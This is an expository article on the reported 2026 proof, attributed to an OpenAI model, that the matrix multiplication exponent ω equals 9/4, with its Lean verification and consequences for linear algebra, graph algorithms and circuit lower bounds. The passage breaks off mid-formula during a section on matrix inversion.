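# What ω = 9/4 fixes for linear algebra, graph algorithms and fine-grained complexity

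## The exponent ω and the proof that it is 9/4

Matrix multiplication combines two square tables of numbers into a third. If A and B are n × n matrices, the entry of the product AB in row i and column j is the sum A_i1·B_1j + A_i2·B_2j + … + A_in·B_nj. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω (omega), describes how fast the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute this product must grow with n. Many algorithms for linear systems, determinants and graphs use matrix multiplication as a subroutine, so their running times contain ω. For more than fifty years mathematicians knew only that ω lies between 2 and a slowly falling upper bound. In November 2026 an AI model at OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4.

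### Strassen's seven products

The schoolbook method computes each of the n² entries of the product separately, with n multiplications for each, so it uses n³ multiplications. For 2 × 2 matrices that makes eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to share work among the entries and manage with seven:

- M₁ = (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂)
- M₂ = (A₂₁ + A₂₂)B₁₁
- M₃ = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂)
- M₄ = A₂₂(B₂₁ − B₁₁)
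- M₅ = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂
- M₆ = (A₂₁ − A₁₁)(B₁₁ + B₁₂)
- M₇ = (A₁₂ − A₂₂)(B₂₁ + B₂₂)

The four entries of the product C = AB are then

- C₁₁ = M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇
- C₁₂ = M₃ + M₅
- C₂₁ = M₂ + M₄
- C₂₂ = M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆

The entry C₁₂ is easy to check. The sum M₃ + M₅ expands to A₁₁B₁₂ − A₁₁B₂₂ + A₁₁B₂₂ + A₁₂B₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, leaving A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂, which is the correct value of C₁₂.

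The identity is not worth using on 2 × 2 matrices of numbers, since it needs 18 additions and subtractions where the schoolbook method needs four. It saves work when applied recursively. Each of the seven products has entries of A on the left and entries of B on the right, so the identity still holds when the entries are themselves matrices, whose order of multiplication matters. We can therefore split two n × n matrices into four blocks each, form seven products of half the size, and compute each of those the same way. If n = 2^k, then k rounds leave 7^k = n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81, multiplications of single numbers, and the additions change only the constant factor. At n = 1024, this is 282,475,249 multiplications, against 1,073,741,824 for the schoolbook method.

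### What ω measures

A field is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division by nonzero elements. The rational, real and complex numbers are fields, and so are 0 and 1 with arithmetic modulo 2. The integers are not a field, because 1/2 is not an integer. An arithmetic circuit over a field is a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and possibly divisions, each applied to inputs, constants or earlier results. A circuit cannot branch on these values or use their binary digits.

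The exponent ω is the infimum, or greatest lower bound, of all t such that circuits with O(n^t) operations can multiply two n × n matrices. A set need not contain its infimum, so there could be algorithms with exponents arbitrarily close to ω but none with exponent exactly ω.

Theorists often count only the nonscalar operations of a circuit, which are the multiplications in which both factors depend on the input and the divisions in which the divisor does. They ignore additions and multiplications by constants. The tensor rank of matrix multiplication is a narrower count (a tensor here is the three-dimensional array of coefficients that describes a bilinear computation). It allows only products of one linear combination of entries of A with one linear combination of entries of B, and it is the least number of such products from which every entry of AB follows by addition and scaling. Strassen's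 identity uses seven nonscalar operations, all of them products of this kind, so the rank for 2 × 2 matrices is at most 7.

All these counts lead to the same exponent. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) defines ω by tensor rank, as the infimum of the numbers τ for which the rank of n × n multiplication is O(n^τ). Strassen's recursion again turns a single identity into a bound on the exponent. If the rank for some fixed size n is at most r, then n^ω ≤ r. The rank of n × n multiplication is therefore at least n^ω for every n, so knowing ω gives a lower bound at every size.

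### Bounds before autumn 2026

After 1969 the upper bound on ω fell in a few large steps and then hardly at all. Bini, Capovani, Romani and Lotti allowed identities with an error that vanishes in the limit, Schönhage showed how to get better bounds by computing several unrelated products together, and in 1987 Strassen introduced the "laser method", which gave ω < 2.479. Coppersmith and Winograd refined it in 1990 and reached 2.3755. Li (2026) points out in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* that later work on this line, up to the bound of 2.371177 in August 2026, changed only the third decimal place. Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall had already explained part of this slowdown by showing that a broad generalisation of the laser method, applied to Coppersmith and Winograd's starting tensor, could not give a bound below 2.3078.

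The best lower bound on ω was 2, which holds because an algorithm has to produce n² outputs. Stronger lower bounds on the number of operations, such as Markus Bläser's bound of about 2.5n² multiplications, improved only the constant in front of n². Many researchers believed that ω = 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of this, and writes that there was never a strong argument for either ω = 2 or ω > 2.

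### The upper bound of October 2026

OpenAI improved the upper bound in three preprints. In the first, its model extended the laser method slightly. The second, from late September, gave ω < 2.258, and the third, from 2 October, gave ω ≤ 9/4, both over the complex numbers. Maier (2026) gives these dates in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Aaronson dates the public release, as part of a large collection of results, to 6 October.

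Within weeks, other researchers had extended and simplified the result. Houxi Lü adapted the key step to fields of every characteristic, and Amanov and colleagues proved ω ≤ 9/4 over every field. OpenAI's argument established the exponent without constructing algorithms. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) supplied explicit algorithms at the end of October. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gave a shorter proof for every field on 9 November, with its own computer-checked version.

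The new idea is easiest to see on an example that Strassen studied in 1987. Take numbers x₀, …, x_q and y₀, …, y_q, and suppose the task is to compute the q sums x₀y_i + x_iy₀. Done directly, this takes 2q multiplications. But for a small number λ,

(x₀ + λx_i)(y₀ + λy_i) − x₀y₀ = λ(x₀y_i + x_iy₀) + λ²x_iy_i.

Dividing by λ and letting λ tend to 0 leaves the wanted sum, so q + 1 products suffice up to a vanishing error. A standard interpolation step removes the error without changing the exponent. The computation contains two small matrix products that share their outputs, the number x₀ times a vector and the number y₀ times another vector. If one could fuse them into a single matrix product of twice the volume, this would give ω ≤ 3·log(q + 1)/log(2q), which is less than 2.322 for q = 3.

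The index i acts as a column index in one half and as a row index in the other, and for four decades nobody could resolve this clash without losing something. The laser method avoided it by giving up part of the structure. OpenAI's model found a way to keep all of the structure by working with very high powers of the pattern instead of a single copy. Li isolates this step and calls it the untwisting lemma. Applied once to Strassen's example, the lemma gives an upper bound of 2.322 on ω, which is lower than every bound the laser method had produced.

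To reach 9/4, the model replaced Strassen's example with the multiplication of polynomials. Two polynomials with a and b coefficients have ab pairs of coefficients, but multiplying them takes only a + b − 1 multiplications, because one can evaluate both at a + b − 1 points, multiply the values, and interpolate. (Over a small finite field, which has too few points, this count holds up to factors that do not affect the exponent.) Polynomial products also contain matrix products, since multiplying a constant by a polynomial with b coefficients is the same as multiplying a number by a vector. The remaining step is to determine how much matrix multiplication one can extract from a polynomial product.

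Doğan and colleagues measure this amount by a symmetric function f(a, b), scaled so that f(1, b) = b. For fixed a, each increase of b by 1 adds no more to f than the one before, because two products with b coefficients yield one with b + 1 and one with b − 1. Also, f(a, 4a − 1) is at least 3·f(a, a), because a product with a long second factor has room for two shorter products at its ends, and a limiting argument like the one with λ gives a third in the middle.

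These facts show how fast f(a, a) must grow. Lengthening the second factor from a to 4a − 1 coefficients takes 3a − 1 steps and adds at least 2·f(a, a). Each step adds no more than the one before, so the first adds at least the average, which is about 2/(3a) of f(a, a). By symmetry, one more coefficient in the other factor adds about the same share. Going from (a, a) to (a + 1, a + 1) therefore multiplies f by at least about 1 + (4/3)/a, so f(a, a) grows at least about as fast as a^(4/3). A polynomial product takes 2a − 1 multiplications, which limits what it can contain to f(a, a) ≤ (2a − 1)^(3/ω). For large a, both bounds can hold only if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, that is, ω ≤ 9/4.

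Pass's algorithm does this squeezing with polynomials. To multiply a polynomial A by each of P₁, …, P_(c+1), it multiplies A by the c differences P_j − zP_(j+1), shifts the results by suitable powers of z, and adds them. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving AP₁ − z^c·AP_(c+1). If c is large enough, these two terms do not overlap, so the algorithm can read off AP₁ and then recover the other products one by one. Pass also fits part of one more product, scaled by a small parameter, into the gap of zeros between the two terms. The c multiplications thus yield c + 2 outputs, and each encoded polynomial is only one coefficient longer than before.

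Repeating the trick in many variables produces a Strassen-like identity for blocks of some fixed size, with an exponent arbitrarily close to (3/2)·log(1 + 3/(c − 1))/log(1 + 2/c). This expression is about 2.367 for c = 10 and 2.261 for c = 100, and it tends to 9/4 as c grows. For every γ > 0, Pass's method multiplies integer matrices with O(n^(9/4+γ)) integer operations. The constants hidden in the O are enormous, and Pass describes the algorithm as "galactic", the usual term for algorithms that would be faster only on inputs too large for any computer.

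Amanov and colleagues showed that no combination of the relations used in the proof can give a bound on ω below 9/4. They constructed a function that satisfies all of those relations and takes exactly the value corresponding to 9/4. This limited only one kind of argument, and a quite different algorithm might still have done better. They also noted that ω would equal 9/4 if their function agreed with one of the invariants of tensors in Strassen's theory, but they did not know whether it did.

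### The lower bound of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a 111-page manuscript with the matching lower bound. By Maier's account, its main theorem is that ω = 9/4 over every field. The manuscript also gives a bound for every n ≥ 2, under which a circuit that multiplies two n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 nonscalar operations, rounded up, not counting additions.

The proof is by contradiction and uses tensor networks to connect matrix multiplication to the problem of deciding whether the words in a list are all different. A tensor network is a graph with a small table of numbers at each node. Each edge stands for an index shared by the tables at its two ends, and one evaluates the network by multiplying the table entries and summing over all values of these indices. For example, the product AB is a network with nodes A and B and a sum over the index that the columns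 of A share with the rows of B. In the proof's networks, each node involves at most three bits, and the whole network tests whether the listed words are distinct. A sorting network, which is a fixed pattern of comparisons that puts any list in order, gives one such test.

Suppose now that some algorithm multiplied matrices with an exponent below 9/4 by a fixed margin. OpenAI's model showed how to use that algorithm to compress a distinctness-testing network, then to compress the result, and so on. But such networks have a minimum cost. Per input bit it is at least some fixed positive power of the word length, even when one network tests many lists at once and shares work among them. Enough rounds of compression would push the cost below this minimum, so the algorithm cannot exist. The proof yields no numerical value for the power, and none is needed. (The minimum cost is a theorem of independent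 interest, with consequences for Boolean circuits.)

The threshold is 9/4 because of the geometry of the compression step. The model assigned each tensor a value that behaves like a distance between the locations of the shared indices. Matrix multiplication has three shared indices, which form a triangle. The critical arrangement is a tripod with three equal arms, and its value gives the ratio 9/4. Deriving the compression from this picture takes up most of the 111 pages and includes carrying out sorting and table lookup inside tensor networks.

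Aaronson was surprised that ω turned out to be a rational number, but more surprised that anyone could prove ω > 2 at all. He had expected that to be not much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

### The bound at particular sizes

Because the bound holds for every n, one can put numbers into it.

| n | n^(9/4)/2 | Bläser's bound, about 2.5n² | Schoolbook method, n³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 640 | 4,096 |
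| 625 | 976,563 | 976,563 | 244,140,625 |
| 1,000 | 2,811,707 | 2,500,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6 × 10^13 | 2.5 × 10^12 | 10^18 |

For matrices smaller than 16 × 16, the new lower bound is weaker than the trivial bound of n², the number of outputs. It passes Bläser's older bound only near n = 625, where n^(1/4) reaches 5. At n = 1000 it is about 2.8 million multiplications, some 12 per cent more than Bläser's. The schoolbook method uses a billion, and Strassen's recursion uses roughly 280 million at the nearby size 1024. This leaves a gap of roughly a factor of 100 between the new bound and Strassen's count, and the October algorithms don't narrow it at this size because their constants are too large. The result is strong asymptotically, because the bound grows faster than n² by a factor of n^(1/4), which exceeds any constant once n is large enough.

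### What the Lean proof covers

OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step. The exact statement of the theorem is in a short separate file, so readers can see what the proof establishes without reading the proof. Maier read that file. The theorem concerns programs without branching that use inputs, constants, addition, subtraction and multiplication, with each operation counted as one unit. The exponent is the infimum of the growth rates that such programs achieve, and the theorem is that it equals 9/4 over every field. The formalisation also covers exact exponents for rectangular matrices.

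In this setting, a program is correct only if each output equals the corresponding entry of AB as a formal polynomial. Over an infinite field this is equivalent to giving the right answer on all inputs, but over a finite field it is a stricter requirement. For example, x² and x are different polynomials that agree at every value modulo 2. The theorem does not rule out a faster program that relies on such agreement.

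The Lean proof omits two parts of the manuscript's theorem, circuits with divisions and the bound n^(9/4)/2 for each fixed n, but both follow from the formal theorem by classical arguments. Those arguments matter because OpenAI warns, in the repository that holds the manuscripts, that some results without a formal proof "could have issues" (quoted in the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). In October it withdrew three unformalised manuscripts in algebraic geometry over a sign error.

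A circuit without divisions that multiplies n × n matrices A and B must use s ≥ n^(9/4)/2 nonscalar multiplications. Every term in the output is an entry of A times an entry of B, so we can discard terms of degree three or more throughout. This leaves s products of linear combinations, each of which may mix entries of both matrices. Such a product has the form (a + b)(a′ + b′), where a and a′ come from A, and b and b′ from B. Only ab′ and a′b contribute to the output. Tensor rank counts products of this kind, so the rank is at most 2s. The rank is also at least n^ω = n^(9/4), which gives the bound.

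Divisions do not help either. Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove them over an infinite field by shifting the inputs to a point where no divisor is zero, expanding each quotient as a power series, and keeping the terms up to degree two. This replaces each division with one multiplication. A circuit over a finite field is also a circuit over any infinite field that contains it, so the bound also holds over finite fields.

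At the end of November, Maier knew of no independent run of the Lean check. Go Check Yourself, a site that audits computer-checked mathematics, reported one in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), dated 5 December. The site rebuilt the proof from source, 592 modules with 257,771 lines, using Lean's standard mathematical library and none of OpenAI's build scripts. Two separately written kernels, one in C++ and one in Rust, accepted the result. The proof has no gaps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. OpenAI's manuscript cites companion preprints for the minimum cost of distinctness-testing networks. The audit shows that the Lean proof includes this result, so the checked theorem does not depend on any companion paper.

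The theorem determines the exponent but not the exact growth of the number of operations. For every γ > 0 there are algorithms that use O(n^(9/4+γ)) operations, with a constant that depends on γ, and every algorithm needs at least n^(9/4)/2. These bounds are consistent with a true operation count of n^(9/4), but also with n^(9/4)·log n, so the value of ω does not determine whether any single algorithm achieves O(n^(9/4)). Computer scientists usually avoid this question by writing n^c for n^(c+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that tends to zero as n grows. With that convention, multiplying two n × n matrices by arithmetic circuits takes n^(9/4) operations.

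## How to tell what the value settles for a given problem

The theorem determines how the number of operations grows for one problem, matrix multiplication, in one model of computation, arithmetic circuits. Reductions connect it to other problems. A reduction from problem P to problem Q solves P using any algorithm for Q, plus some extra computation. If the extra computation is small, a fast algorithm for Q gives a fast algorithm for P. Lower bounds therefore transfer from P to Q, because if P has no fast algorithm, neither does Q. What ω = 9/4 means for a given problem depends on which way the reduction runs and whether it stays inside arithmetic circuits, because the theorem's lower bound holds only there.

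### The direction of the reduction

Statements that contain ω fall into four cases.

1. The problem reduces to matrix multiplication and matrix multiplication reduces to the problem, both by arithmetic circuits. The exponent of the problem is then exactly 9/4. Matrix inversion and the determinant are examples.
2. The problem reduces to matrix multiplication, but nobody knows an efficient reduction the other way. The running time improves, because 9/4 replaces the August bound of 2.371177, and no lower bound follows. Algorithms for cliques and matchings in graphs are of this kind.
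3. A hypothesised lower bound contains ω. Its number changes, and it remains a hypothesis.
4. The result assumed that ω = 2. The assumption is false, so we have to rework the result or drop it.

A single paper often contains several relevant statements, such as an algorithm, a hardness result and a remark on what would follow from ω = 2. Each needs its own answer about what ω = 9/4 settles.

Squaring a matrix is a simple example of the first case. Any algorithm that multiplies two matrices can square one by multiplying it by itself. Conversely, if A and B are n × n matrices, the 2n × 2n matrix with A in the upper right block, B in the lower left block and zeros elsewhere has a square with AB in the upper left block and BA in the lower right. A circuit that squares 2n × 2n matrices therefore multiplies n × n matrices with no extra operations. So squaring also has exponent 9/4, and squaring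 an m × m matrix, for even m, needs at least (m/2)^(9/4)/2 nonscalar operations, which is about m^(9/4)/9.5.

The reduction lost a factor of about 4.8 because it doubled the size of the matrix, but a constant factor does not affect the exponent. If a reduction instead turned n × n matrices into an instance with n^1.1 rows, the exponent of the lower bound would fall to 2.25/1.1, or about 2.05. The exponent also depends on whether the input is measured by rows or entries. An n × n matrix has N = n² entries, so a multiplication time of n^(9/4) is N^(9/8) in terms of entries.

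A hypothesised lower bound that depends on ω gets weaker when ω falls. The k-clique hypothesis puts the time for finding k mutually joined vertices in a graph at n^(ωk/3). For k = 12, that was n^9.48 with the August bound on ω and is now n^9. The proof that ω = 9/4 does not help confirm the hypothesis, and a hypothesis may also be false for reasons unrelated to ω. For years, many hardness results assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), a conjecture about how slowly any algorithm must solve satisfiability problems. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI refuted SETH in October, along with a weaker hypothesis that it implies.

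A theorem of the form "if ω = 2, then …" is still true, but it no longer has any application. We can sometimes recover a weaker result by substituting ω = 9/4 into a formula. For example, a running time of n^((3+ω)/2), which would have been n^2.5 if ω = 2, is n^2.625. If the proof uses ω = 2 in a way that does not reduce to a formula, someone has to go through it again to see what still holds. Any conjecture that implies ω = 2 is false.

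### Carrying the upper bound to ordinary computers

Most algorithms in computer science run on the word RAM, the standard model of a real computer. Its memory consists of O(log n)-bit words, and it can branch, use a number as an address and manipulate individual bits. It cannot store an arbitrary complex number, so OpenAI's first proof of ω ≤ 9/4, which used exact complex arithmetic, did not apply to it directly.

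Pass's algorithm closes this gap because it uses only integers, and these stay small. The algorithm applies a fixed identity recursively, to a depth proportional to log n. Each level increases the size of the numbers by at most a constant factor, including the factor from clearing denominators, which the algorithm divides out at the end. Over all levels, the numbers therefore grow by a factor of at most a fixed power of n. If the input entries fit into a constant number of words, so do all intermediate results, and each arithmetic operation takes a constant number of steps.

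One can also calculate modulo a prime. An identity with fractional coefficients holds modulo p as long as p divides none of the denominators, which is true of every large enough prime. Di Gravina (2026) does this in *Batch range mode in O(n+Q)^1.395*, which gives an algorithm for finding the most frequent element in each of many intervals of an array. The prime must exceed a constant that depends on how close the exponent should be to its limit, and a simple sieve finds such a prime.

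Boolean matrix multiplication is the product of two matrices of zeros and ones, with OR in place of addition and AND in place of multiplication. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if some k has A_ik = B_kj = 1. We can compute this product by multiplying the matrices as integers and then replacing every nonzero entry by 1, which takes n² further steps. This works because each entry of the integer product counts the values of k that qualify. We can also multiply modulo a prime larger than n, since it divides none of the counts from 1 to n. Multiplying modulo 2 would fail when two values of k qualify, because the 1s they contribute add up to zero.

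Boolean matrix multiplication therefore takes time n^(9/4) on the word RAM. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates that each compute one bit from two others. The same bound holds for the number of gates in such a circuit, because arithmetic on O(log n)-bit numbers needs only (log n)^O(1) gates.

ω is now known to be the same for every field, so a reduction that works over the rational numbers in one direction and modulo a prime in the other gives matching bounds. Earlier authors had to allow for ω varying between fields, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did in the paper that lowered the upper bound to 2.37286.

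### Why the lower bound does not follow

The most obvious difference between an arithmetic circuit and a word RAM program is that the program can choose its next step based on the data, while the circuit does the same operations on every input. Over the real numbers, branching alone does not help. A program that only does arithmetic, compares numbers and branches follows one of finitely many paths on each run, so at least one path must handle every input in some small region. Along that path the program is an ordinary circuit, and a circuit that computes the right polynomials throughout a region computes them everywhere, so the bound of n^(9/4)/2 operations applies to that path.

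Access to the digits of a number matters more, because it can reduce the number of multiplications. Computing 3·2 + 5·7 = 41 normally takes two. But we can combine 3 and 5 into 5003, and 2 and 7 into 2007. The product of these numbers is 10,041,021, and its middle digits, 041, are the answer. This takes only one multiplication, but an arithmetic circuit has no operation for reading out the middle digits.

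On a machine with words of unlimited length, we could pack a row of A into one number and a column of B into another. Each entry of the product would then take one multiplication and the whole matrix would take O(n²) operations, so the lower bound of n^(9/4) is false for such a machine. Words on the word RAM have only O(log n) bits, so this packing saves about a factor of log n at most, which does not change the exponent. But nobody has proved that every way of using the bits saves so little.

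Table lookup is another operation that arithmetic circuits lack. In 1970 Arlazarov, Dinic, Kronrod and Faradzhev used it for Boolean matrix multiplication. Their method divides the rows of B into groups of about log n rows and stores the OR of every subset of each group in a table. It then uses log n bits of A at a time as an address in the table. This is faster than the schoolbook method by a factor of log n, a much smaller improvement than the algebraic algorithms give.

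Boolean matrix multiplication also requires less than the ordinary product, since its output shows only whether each count is zero. The known fast algorithms still compute the counts, because they cancel unwanted terms by subtraction and OR has no inverse. A faster algorithm might determine which counts are zero without computing them.

A similar gap exists for arithmetic programs over small fields, because the theorem does not cover programs that compute the right values from the wrong polynomial. For example, a program that outputs x²y instead of xy is correct on every input modulo 2. The proof of the lower bound for circuits discards all terms of degree three or more, which would remove this program's entire output.

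Algorithms of Strassen's type cannot exploit this, because every term they produce is one entry of A times one entry of B, and two different polynomials made up of such terms always disagree on some input of zeros and ones. These algorithms therefore cannot beat the exponent 9/4, even modulo 2. A program that did would have to multiply products by one another or use operations outside arithmetic.

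For Boolean circuits, then, the question is open. Bill Gasarch's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Lance Fortnow, reports the general expectation that n^2.25 is a lower bound there too and that nobody will prove it for a long time. According to the same blog's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof that the permanent of a matrix has no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits settles the algebraic analogue of P versus NP. P versus NP itself, which concerns Boolean computation, is also still open.

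### A lower bound for Boolean circuits after all

OpenAI's November manuscript contains a new lower bound for Boolean circuits, but on a different problem, testing whether the words in a list are all distinct. Its proof that ω ≥ 9/4 needed a lower bound for tensor networks that perform this test, which implies a minimum size for ordinary circuits that do the same.

The exact statement is about lists of 2^w words of 2w bits each, so the input has n = 2w·2^w bits. There is a constant η > 0 such that, for all large enough w, every Boolean circuit that decides whether the words are distinct has more than n(w^η − 3)/4 gates. Each gate may compute any function of two bits, and any number of other gates may use its output. Since w is roughly log n, the bound grows like n·(log n)^η.

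This is only slightly more than linear, but earlier bounds for problems of this kind had not got past linear. The best sorting networks give an upper bound of O(n log n) gates, because sorting puts equal words next to each other. The minimum number of gates therefore lies between n·(log n)^η and n·log n. Because the value of η is unknown, we can't say at what size the lower bound becomes useful. If η were 1/10, for example, w^η would reach 3 only at w = 59,049, which corresponds to lists of 2^59,049 words.

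Two outsiders, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT, noticed the result while reading the manuscript, and *New Scientist* reported it on 4 December. OpenAI had not drawn attention to it, according to Faisal's (2026) summary of that report, *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*. Zamir called the manuscript "poorly written, long and obfuscated", but he was confident that the bound is correct and said that extending the Lean check to it would take only a little more mathematics.

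Go Check Yourself supplied this extra part. OpenAI's Lean proof covers tensor networks, and the manuscript makes the step from circuits to networks only in prose, though the step is quite natural. An AND gate with inputs x and y and output z becomes a table whose entry is 1 if z equals x AND y, and 0 otherwise. Other gates get similar tables. Where several gates use the same bit, further tables force the copies to agree. Each table involves three bits, as the networks in the proof require. For a given input, exactly one assignment of bits to the wires satisfies all the tables, so the sum over all assignments, modulo 2, is the circuit's output.

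A circuit with n inputs and s gates converts to a network with at most n + 3s + 2 nodes, so a small circuit for distinctness would give a small network, which OpenAI's theorem rules out. Go Check Yourself proved this conversion in Lean and derived the circuit bound from OpenAI's theorem. Two independent kernels accepted the proof. The paper also constructed a working circuit for every w ≥ 1, with at most 4n² gates, to make sure the theorem is about circuits that exist.

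A Boolean bound found on the way to ω = 9/4 would transfer to Boolean matrix multiplication if one could show that a small circuit for Boolean products leads to a small circuit for distinctness. OpenAI's proof includes such a step only for arithmetic algorithms. A fast arithmetic algorithm is a polynomial identity, which holds for all elements of the field and remains valid when the network sums over its indices. A Boolean circuit provides no such identity because it is correct only on zeros and ones.

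Even a perfect transfer would not be enough, because it would give only the trivial exponent of 2. Two n × n matrices of zeros and ones have 2n² bits, so a bound of the same form would be n² times a power of log n.

### Triangle detection as a worked example

Triangle detection is the problem of deciding whether a graph with n vertices contains three vertices that are all joined to one another. In 1978 Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh reduced it to matrix multiplication. Let A be the adjacency matrix of the graph, with A_ij = 1 if vertices i and j are joined and 0 otherwise. The entry of A² in row i and column j is the number of vertices joined to both i and j. The graph contains a triangle exactly when this number is positive for some joined pair, and checking all pairs takes n² steps. The upper bound carries over to the word RAM, so triangle detection takes time n^(9/4), compared with n^2.3712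 under the August bound.

A lower bound requires a reduction in the other direction. Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams found one from Boolean matrix multiplication in 2010. It uses a graph with three layers of n vertices each, for the rows of A, the middle index k and the columns of B. The graph has an edge between row i and k if A_ik = 1, between k and column j if B_kj = 1, and between every row and every column. Row i and column j lie in a common triangle exactly when entry (i, j) of the Boolean product is 1.

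Next, divide each layer into groups of n^(1/3) vertices, which makes n² combinations of three groups. In each combination, search for a triangle. Whenever the search finds one, record a 1 for its row and column and delete the edge between them, then search again. Each search either deletes an edge or finishes a combination, so there are at most 2n² searches, all on graphs with 3n^(1/3) vertices. If triangle detection takes time n^c, the Boolean product takes time n^(2+c/3). (Finding a triangle is no harder than detecting one, up to a constant factor, since one can keep halving the groups.)

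The reduction turns a triangle detection algorithm with exponent c below 3 into a Boolean matrix multiplication algorithm with exponent 2 + c/3, which is also below 3. However, it loses too much to transfer a lower bound of 9/4. If Boolean matrix multiplication were proven to need time n^(9/4), then 2 + c/3 would have to be at least 9/4, so c would only have to be at least 3/4. This is weaker than the trivial bound of 2, which holds because reading the graph takes about n² steps. Triangle detection is therefore a clear instance of the second case, because its running time has improved and its true exponent is 9/4 under the k-clique hypothesis for k = 3, but the only proven lower bound is the trivial one.

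The answer changes if the problem is to compute a polynomial. Suppose every edge between the three layers has a weight, and let A, B and C be the matrices of weights between layers one and two, two and three, and three and one. The polynomial is the sum of A_ij·B_jk·C_ki over all i, j and k, which adds up the products of the weights around every triangle. A circuit can compute AB and then combine it with C in n² further multiplications, so the exponent is at most 9/4.

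In 1983 Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved that any circuit for a single polynomial yields a circuit for all its partial derivatives with at most three times as many nonscalar operations. The derivative of the weighted sum with respect to C_ki is the entry of AB in row i and column k, so a circuit for the sum yields a circuit for the matrix product. The circuit for the sum therefore needs at least n^(9/4)/6 nonscalar operations. The exponent of the weighted problem is exactly 9/4, but the yes-or-no question about the same kind of graph has no such bound.

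### Common misreadings

A running time of n^ω doesn't show that a problem is as hard as matrix multiplication, though people often take it that way. For example, we can test whether AB = C by multiplying A and B, in time n^(9/4), but in 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster method. It picks a random vector x of zeros and ones and compares A(Bx) with Cx, which takes about 3n² multiplications. If AB and C differ, each trial detects this with probability at least 1/2, so twenty trials miss it less than once in a million. Maier notes more generally that problems with ω in their running times may have better algorithms that use other approaches.

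Another error is to insert 9/4 into a result whose author chose a parameter using the exponents of rectangular products. Suppose that one part of an algorithm takes time n^(3−k) and another multiplies an n × n^k matrix by an n^k × n matrix, where we can choose k between 0 and 1. The best choice makes the two parts take equal time. If we use n^(9/4) as the time for the product, we get k = 3/4 and a total of n^2.25. But the matrices are narrower than n × n, so we can cut them into squares of side n^k. This gives n^(2−2k) products that take time n^(9k/4) each, or n^(2+k/4) altogether. The best choice is then k = 4/5, and the total falls to n^2.2. Direct algorithms for rectangular products are faster than cutting into squares, so the best total is lower still.

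The exponent in di Gravina's algorithm for range mode comes from a calculation of this type. For n array elements and Q intervals, the running time is (n + Q)^τ, where τ = 5 − √13 ≈ 1.394 is a root of x² − 10x + 12 = 0. This exponent results from balancing the parts of the algorithm against a curve of rectangular exponents. Because τ is irrational, it could not have come from putting ω = 9/4 into an old formula that only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides whole numbers and ω. When a paper gives its exponent only as a decimal, one has to solve the balance again.

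A smaller exponent also doesn't mean that computers will multiply matrices faster, because the new algorithms have enormous constants. Pass's construction shows roughly how large they are. It has two parameters, a number c and the number of polynomial variables, 2d. One step computes w products with w columns each from 2w − 1 products with c^(2d) columns each, where w is at most (c + 2)^(2d). This reduces the total number of columns only if w is greater than about 2c^(2d). For c = 100, which allows exponents down to about 2.261, that requires at least 36 variables, and w is then greater than 10^72.

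An algorithm with exponent 9/4 would be impractical even with a far smaller constant. Ignoring constants, it is faster than Strassen's method by a factor of about n^0.557. If its constant were 10^10 times as large as Strassen's, it would become faster only near n = 10^18, where the matrices have 10^36 entries.

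## Matrix inversion, determinants and factorisations

Inverting a matrix, computing its determinant and factorising it into triangular matrices all have exponent exactly 9/4. In each case, a circuit for the problem yields a circuit for matrix multiplication with the same exponent, and vice versa. Most of these reductions are forty or fifty years old, and the standard account is the textbook by Bürgisser, Clausen and Shokrollahi. *Computational Complexity and Numerical Stability of Linear Problems* (Holtz and Shomron, 2009) gives such reductions as the reason numerical linear algebra puts so much emphasis on matrix multiplication. The reductions already showed that all these exponents equal ω, but its value was unknown until November 2026.

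### Multiplying by inverting

Let A and B be n × n matrices, and write I for the identity matrix. The 3n × 3n matrix X below has an inverse that contains the product AB:

```
      ( I  A  0 )             ( I  -A  AB )
X  =  ( 0  I  B )     X⁻¹  =  ( 0   I  -B )
      ( 0  0  I )             ( 0   0   I )
```

Multiplying X by X⁻¹ confirms this, since the top right block is AB + A(−B) = 0 and the other blocks are easier to check. Any method that inverts N × N matrices, with N = 3n, can therefore also multiply n × n matrices, so it needs at least (N/3)^(9/4)/2 nonscalar operations. Because X is triangular, the exponent is at least 9/4 even for inverting triangular matrices.

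This argument has one gap, which is that an inversion circuit that is correct for almost all matrices may divide by zero on some. For example, Gaussian elimination can start by dividing by the lower left entry, which works for most matrices but fails for X, where that entry is 0. Strassen's method for removing divisions, described below, closes the gap and also gives a better bound.

### Inverting by multiplying

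For the upper bound, we divide a matrix M of even size into four square blocks, with A and B in the top row and C and D in the bottom row. Eliminating C turns D into the Schur complement S = D − CA⁻¹B.

```
M    =  ( A  B )
        ( C  D )

M⁻¹  =  ( A⁻¹ + A⁻¹BS⁻¹CA⁻¹    -A⁻¹BS⁻¹ )
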